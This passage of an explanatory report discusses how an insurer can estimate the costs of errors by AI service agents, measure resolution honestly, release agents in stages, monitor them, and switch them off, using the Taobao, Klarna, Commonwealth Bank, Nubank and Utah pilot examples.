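3. Estimate the loss, including what the customer loses. If the insurer counts only its own costs, a wrong refusal looks like a saving.

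4. Estimate how many errors somebody would catch and reverse before they did harm.

5. Multiply, rank the results, and look for the cheapest safeguard for the tasks at the top.

This table applies the method to a million calls. All the figures are invented.

| Error | Number a year | Share that ends in a loss | Average loss | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals another customer's data | 100 | 100% | $5,000 | $500,000 |
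| States the wrong terms | 10,000 | 10% | $300 | $300,000 |
| Pays into the wrong bank account | 20 | 50% | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Opens the same claim twice | 5,000 | 2% | $200 | $20,000 |

The agent states the wrong terms in 1 percent of calls, and one in ten of those customers relies on the answer. It reveals another customer's data in 0.01 percent of calls, but these disclosures cost more in total than the wrong terms because each one is expensive and can't be undone. Duplicate claims are 50 times as common as disclosures but cost 4 percent as much, since a claims handler usually spots the second claim and closes it.

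The ranking depends on rough estimates. If there were fewer than 60 disclosures a year instead of 100, wrong answers about terms would cost more than disclosures. The insurer would need about 50,000 test calls without a disclosure to show that the rate was that low, so it is better off preventing disclosures by design. A search that returns no record until the caller's street matches would prevent many of them at little cost. Wrong answers about terms are common enough to measure, so the insurer can make one change at a time and see whether it reduces them.

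Having a person check every write is not always worthwhile. Suppose the agent makes 20,000 payments a year, its errors would lose at most 50,000 dollars, and each check costs 3 dollars. Checking every payment would cost 60,000 dollars, which is more than the checks could save. A payment tool that takes the amount and the account from the record prevents most of the same errors and costs almost nothing per payment.

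An agent's reliability depends on the number of requests in a call as well as their type. In the simulated phone calls of *VAmoS Part Deux*, agents completed 56 percent of calls with two requests, 35 percent with three and 24 percent with four. The two-request figure implies a success rate of about 75 percent per request if requests succeed independently, which would give 42 percent for three requests and 32 percent for four. Agents did worse partly because they sometimes left a confirmed action undone when the caller raised the next request. An insurer might therefore let its agent handle a change of address unsupervised when it is the only request, but have software check for unfinished actions before a call with several requests ends.

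Regulators and banks already sort tasks in similar ways. Utah lets companies test AI in regulated work under temporary agreements, but it is less willing to allow a test when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, sends simple questions to a bot and handles regulated matters such as fraud disputes through a fixed process. Customers whose words suggest that they are vulnerable go to a human specialist, according to Tarre (2026) in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*.

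### What "resolved" can mean

Companies seldom publish error rates for their agents. They more often publish the share of conversations the agent resolved, which usually means it did not hand them over to a person. Gupta and colleagues call this the self-service rate. But a conversation can also end without a handover because the customer gave up, phoned instead, or believed a wrong answer.

Commonwealth Bank says about 84.6 percent of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were "resolved end to end within the messaging channel". An interaction might count as resolved under that wording even if the customer stopped typing and rang the bank. The figure also excludes the phone lines, which take about 50,000 calls a day.

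An AI agent can finish a chat without handing it to a person and still leave the customer's problem unsolved. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace, in which the service agent finished 35 percent of its 11,069 chats without a person stepping in. Across all chats in the study, including those that people handled, 43 percent of customers contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days. If customers returned at that rate after the chats the agent finished alone, it fully dealt with only about 20 percent of its chats.

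An insurer can calculate a more useful resolution rate by subtracting the failures it can find. Suppose its agent has 100,000 conversations and hands 15,000 over to staff, so the insurer could advertise a resolution rate of 85 percent. Of the other 85,000 customers, 6,000 leave partway through and another 12,000 get in touch again about the same matter by chat, phone or email within a week. Reviewers check a random sample of the remaining 67,000 conversations against the records and find that the agent got 5 percent wrong. That leaves about 63,700 correctly resolved conversations, or 64 percent of the original 100,000.

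Paying a supplier for each resolved conversation also discourages handovers. Utah avoids this problem in its agreements for medical AI, which require companies to treat a handover as the tool working correctly and are written so that a company gains nothing from making fewer handovers.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Two companies that cut back on human service have publicly changed course. One of them, the Swedish payments company Klarna, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time representatives. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting too much weight on cost had lowered quality and that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. The Polish article *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees") (Chum, 2026) reports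 that the company found it needed experts for complicated cases. In Klarna's own announcement, the 700 was an estimate of the assistant's workload, not a count of dismissals.

Klarna continues to use AI, and on November 17, 2026, it gave a small group of users a new AI assistant for shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users*.

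Commonwealth Bank said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, admitting it had been wrong to treat the jobs as redundant. It has since expanded its use of AI. Its new platform handles more than two million conversations a month, and the bank plans to use its customer-routing agent outside its retail business too, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

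Neither company published error rates, so these reversals are little evidence of how accurate the agents were. The Australian case does show why a company should count the calls that still reach its staff before it cuts jobs. The number of calls a bot answers is a poor measure of how much work it saves them, because some callers will ring again and others would never have phoned a person.

### Agents and people on the same chats

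The Taobao trial is one of the few randomised comparisons of a service agent with human workers. It ran in August 2024 and covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba's software marked about 6 percent of the chats as standard enough for the agent. One group of workers handled all their chats themselves. The other group supervised the agent on the standard chats, took over when necessary, and handled the rest themselves.

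On the standard chats, using the agent cut the average duration by 17 percent and did not significantly change repeat contacts, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. On the other chats, workers with the agent's help were slightly faster and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because they switched between customers less often. Across all chats, ratings did not change significantly. A company that evaluated only the agent's chats would have missed the improvement in the others.

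Wang and colleagues also compared each chat that the agent started with a similar one that a person had handled from the beginning.

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handover | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
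| Worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −3 points, possibly chance | −0.52 |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |

Handovers worked well when the agent had reached a technical limit but badly when the customer was already annoyed. Workers who took over after the software detected frustration sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw these chats as lost causes. The insurer should therefore hand the chat to a worker at the first sign of trouble, such as a second failed look-up, instead of waiting for the customer to complain.

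The comparison in the table's first row probably makes the agent look better than it was. Chats that never needed a handover were presumably easier than average, and matching on the customer, the worker and the topic can't fully correct for that. However, the agent dates from 2024, so a current one might do better.

Nubank's comparison has a similar weakness. Its AI agents scored 6 to 10 points below expert human representatives on customer satisfaction in card delivery, credit limits and product explanations. But the agents pass customers to people when they are unsure or can't retrieve the data they need, so the human representatives probably get more of the hard cases. The gap might be wider if both handled the same mix of customers.

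A finding of "no significant difference" does not prove that an agent is as good as a person, since a small trial can easily miss a real gap. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) avoids this problem by setting in advance how much worse an agent may be. It compares Javo, a sales agent that tells customers it is an AI, with 59 human chat associates on 20 websites, including hotel and furniture sites. Javo counts as good enough only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in sales rules out a shortfall of 10 percent or more. An insurer could set a similar limit for wrong answers about policy terms and have people grade calls without knowing whether the agent or a human handled them. If human representatives are wrong in 2 percent of calls and the insurer will accept at most 2.5 percent from the agent, the insurer needs roughly 12,000 graded calls from each.

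Few studies other than *InsClaimBench* measure how often people get the same tasks wrong. In that study, claims experts beat every model, but they had fuller access to the rules. An early result from medicine was more favourable to AI. In Utah's trial of Doctronic, an AI that renews prescriptions, clinicians agreed with its recommendations as often as they agreed with one another, according to slides from the State of Utah. If two clinicians agree on only 95 percent of cases, a system can't be expected to agree with each of them on 99 percent. Reviewers can also agree with a wrong recommendation, especially when they see it before they decide.

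### The standard an agent should meet

One view is that an agent only has to make fewer or less harmful errors than the people it replaces. If human representatives state the wrong terms in 1.5 percent of a million calls, then at the losses in the earlier example, their mistakes cost 450,000 dollars a year and the agent's cost 300,000. Waiting until the agent is nearly perfect would therefore cost the insurer's customers 150,000 dollars a year. They would also go without an agent that answers at night and without a queue.

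This argument is incomplete because it relies only on the average number of errors, and an agent's errors can be correlated. If representatives make independent mistakes in 1 percent of a million calls a year, the yearly total will almost always be between 9,800 and 10,200. An agent could also average 10,000 errors a year by making 5,000 in each of nine years and 55,000 in the tenth, after a bad update. A claims department with enough staff to correct 15,000 cases a year could not correct all of the tenth year's errors in time.

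People can also make correlated errors, as when one mistaken training memo misleads a whole office. Once somebody notices a correlated error, the other cases are easier to trace than a tired representative's unrelated slips, which the insurer would have to find one at a time, because it can search its logs for every customer who received the same wrong answer.

How quickly the insurer notices therefore matters as much as the error rate. The number of customers a fault reaches is

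customers affected = calls per day × share of calls affected × days until somebody stops it

An insurer that receives a million calls a year handles about 2,740 a day. A fault that affects 5 percent of them reaches about 5,750 customers if it lasts six weeks, as the Instagram takeovers did, but 274 if the insurer stops it after two days.

It is reasonable to require only that an agent do better than people on average when the insurer can find and reverse its errors, such as duplicate claims. That standard is too weak for errors such as payments to strangers and disclosures of private data. For tasks where those errors could happen, the insurer should also limit how many customers a single fault can affect, and show in a drill before launch that the limit works.

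### Releasing an agent in stages

Staged release limits the damage from faults that tests have missed. For example, Utah approved a trial of AI prescriptions for acne in October 2026, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The company, Nolla Health, has adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. Its AI can then prescribe from a fixed list of creams and other skin treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

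ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.

2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.

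3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involved a side effect or a handover.

The state's description matches these intervals, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious harm to patients and the state's written approval. If it misses a target, it stays at its current stage.

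The 95 percent target is not very demanding, because Nolla said at launch that clinicians already agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations. A hundred patients without serious harm would also rule out only serious-harm rates above about 3 percent. The narrow list of mild treatments protects patients more, since a wrong choice among them seldom does lasting damage.

Utah asks for more from Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the AI's first 250 decisions before the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 98 percent of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99 percent. The state also tightened its rules for Doctronic, which could at first move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total. Each group of medicines now has to reach 250 separately, so a long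 record with common drugs no longer counts towards rarer ones. An insurer should likewise assess each task separately, because even ten thousand correct answers about claim status are no evidence that an agent can safely change a customer's bank details.

About three months into the Doctronic trial, clinicians were still approving every request. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents by then, but also no robust evidence of benefits. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford criticised the agreement for not making clear how far Doctronic would be accountable if the AI's errors injured patients. Utah now requires a named physician to be responsible for each prescription, and the company must either carry insurance that covers the AI's errors or self-insure. An insurer should likewise decide before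 launch who is responsible for the agent's mistakes and who pays for them.

For water-damage claims, the insurer could begin by having a person approve each claim before the agent opens it. After a few hundred claims with no serious error, the agent could open claims itself while a person reads each one the next day. The insurer could then check only a sample of claims and gradually increase the share of calls the agent handles. Each stage has to last long enough for errors to come to light, because a customer who has received a wrong answer about her cover may not discover it until the builder's bill arrives two months later.

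The company must also wait for the results of each stage. Alibaba gave its agent to all workers the day after the Taobao trial ended, before it could know how many customers from the trial's final week would contact it again.

### Monitoring after launch

Software should check every write, because the most expensive errors are often too rare for people to find by sampling. If reviewers read 2,000 random calls from the million in the example, they will come across about 20 with wrong terms, but they have only an 18 percent chance of seeing even one disclosure. Every hour, the insurer can search its records for:

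- a write to a policy whose holder is not the customer verified on that call
- two claims for the same policy and date
- a payment without an earlier approval, or for a different amount
- a call in which the agent promised to open a claim and no claim exists
- an unusual rise in sensitive actions, such as changes of email address

These searches need a complete log of the agent's tool calls. Nubank records the inputs, outputs, delays and errors of every call, and masks sensitive fields.

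People should check a random sample of conversations against the records and the insurance policy every week, since a false answer can look convincing in a transcript. They should also check extra conversations from risky groups, such as those involving payments or angry customers, but calculate the overall error rate only from the random sample.

Changes take time to detect even with a fairly large sample. Suppose the insurer reads 400 calls a week and normally finds four wrong answers about terms. If it investigates whenever it finds nine or more, it will have about one false alarm a year. If the true error rate doubles, the insurer will have only about a 41 percent chance of noticing in any given week. Pooling four weeks of calls raises the chance to about 90 percent, but by then the agent will have given wrong answers to hundreds more customers.

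An LLM judge can read every call and point people to suspicious ones, but the insurer has to check the judge's verdicts against human labels. Nubank had three analysts label a few hundred conversations for most of its checks, then tuned the judges' instructions to match those labels. On four checks, the tuned judges agreed with the analysts between 73 and 89 percent of the time. That level of agreement is high enough to choose which calls people read first, but too low to estimate an error rate of 1 percent.

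The insurer should rerun its full set of tests whenever it changes the model, the standing instructions, a tool or a company rule. Nubank does this before every change of model and keeps separate past results for each model. Its tests also predicted live results well. Versions of its card-delivery agent that failed fewer tests tended to have more satisfied customers.

A supplier can also change a model without changing its name, so the insurer should run a smaller set of tests every day, even when it has changed nothing itself. The set should include the cases most likely to cause expensive errors, such as two customers with the same name, a loss above the policy's limit, and a payment that nobody has approved. When the insurer changes a rule, it should first update the correct answers in the tests, which would otherwise still mark answers that follow the old rule as correct.

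### When to switch the agent off

Before launching the agent, the insurer should write down the conditions for switching it off, while nobody is under pressure to keep it running. In Utah, a company whose AI approves prescriptions must report a serious injury, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The report immediately suspends the AI's authority to decide on its own, and physicians go back to approving every prescription.

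An insurer will rarely need to shut down everything, so it should be able to switch off each task separately.

| What happens | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| The agent makes one payment without approval | Stops all payments by the agent at once |
| The agent reveals one customer's data to another | Stops record searches for callers who have not logged in |
| Reviewers find nine wrong answers about terms in a week | Reads another 400 calls the next day, and sends questions about cover to people if the rate is still high |
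| The daily tests fail after a change | Returns to the previous version |
| The agent fails far more callers with one accent at the identity check | Offers those callers the keypad or a person while engineers look for the cause |

Anyone on duty should be able to stop payments without asking a manager. Restarting them should require a second person's approval, a known cause of the problem, and a new test that the old version fails.

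To switch off an agent, an insurer also needs enough people to take the calls. If the average call lasts 8 minutes and a representative can spend six hours a day on calls, the insurer would need about 61 representatives to replace an agent that takes 2,740 calls a day. If it switches the agent off only for the 5 percent of calls that involve payments, it would need about three. An insurer that has dismissed most of its representatives may be unable to switch off a faulty agent. It should therefore keep enough trained people for its riskiest tasks, give them some of those calls every week to keep them in practice, and rehearse switching the agent off on an ordinary working day.
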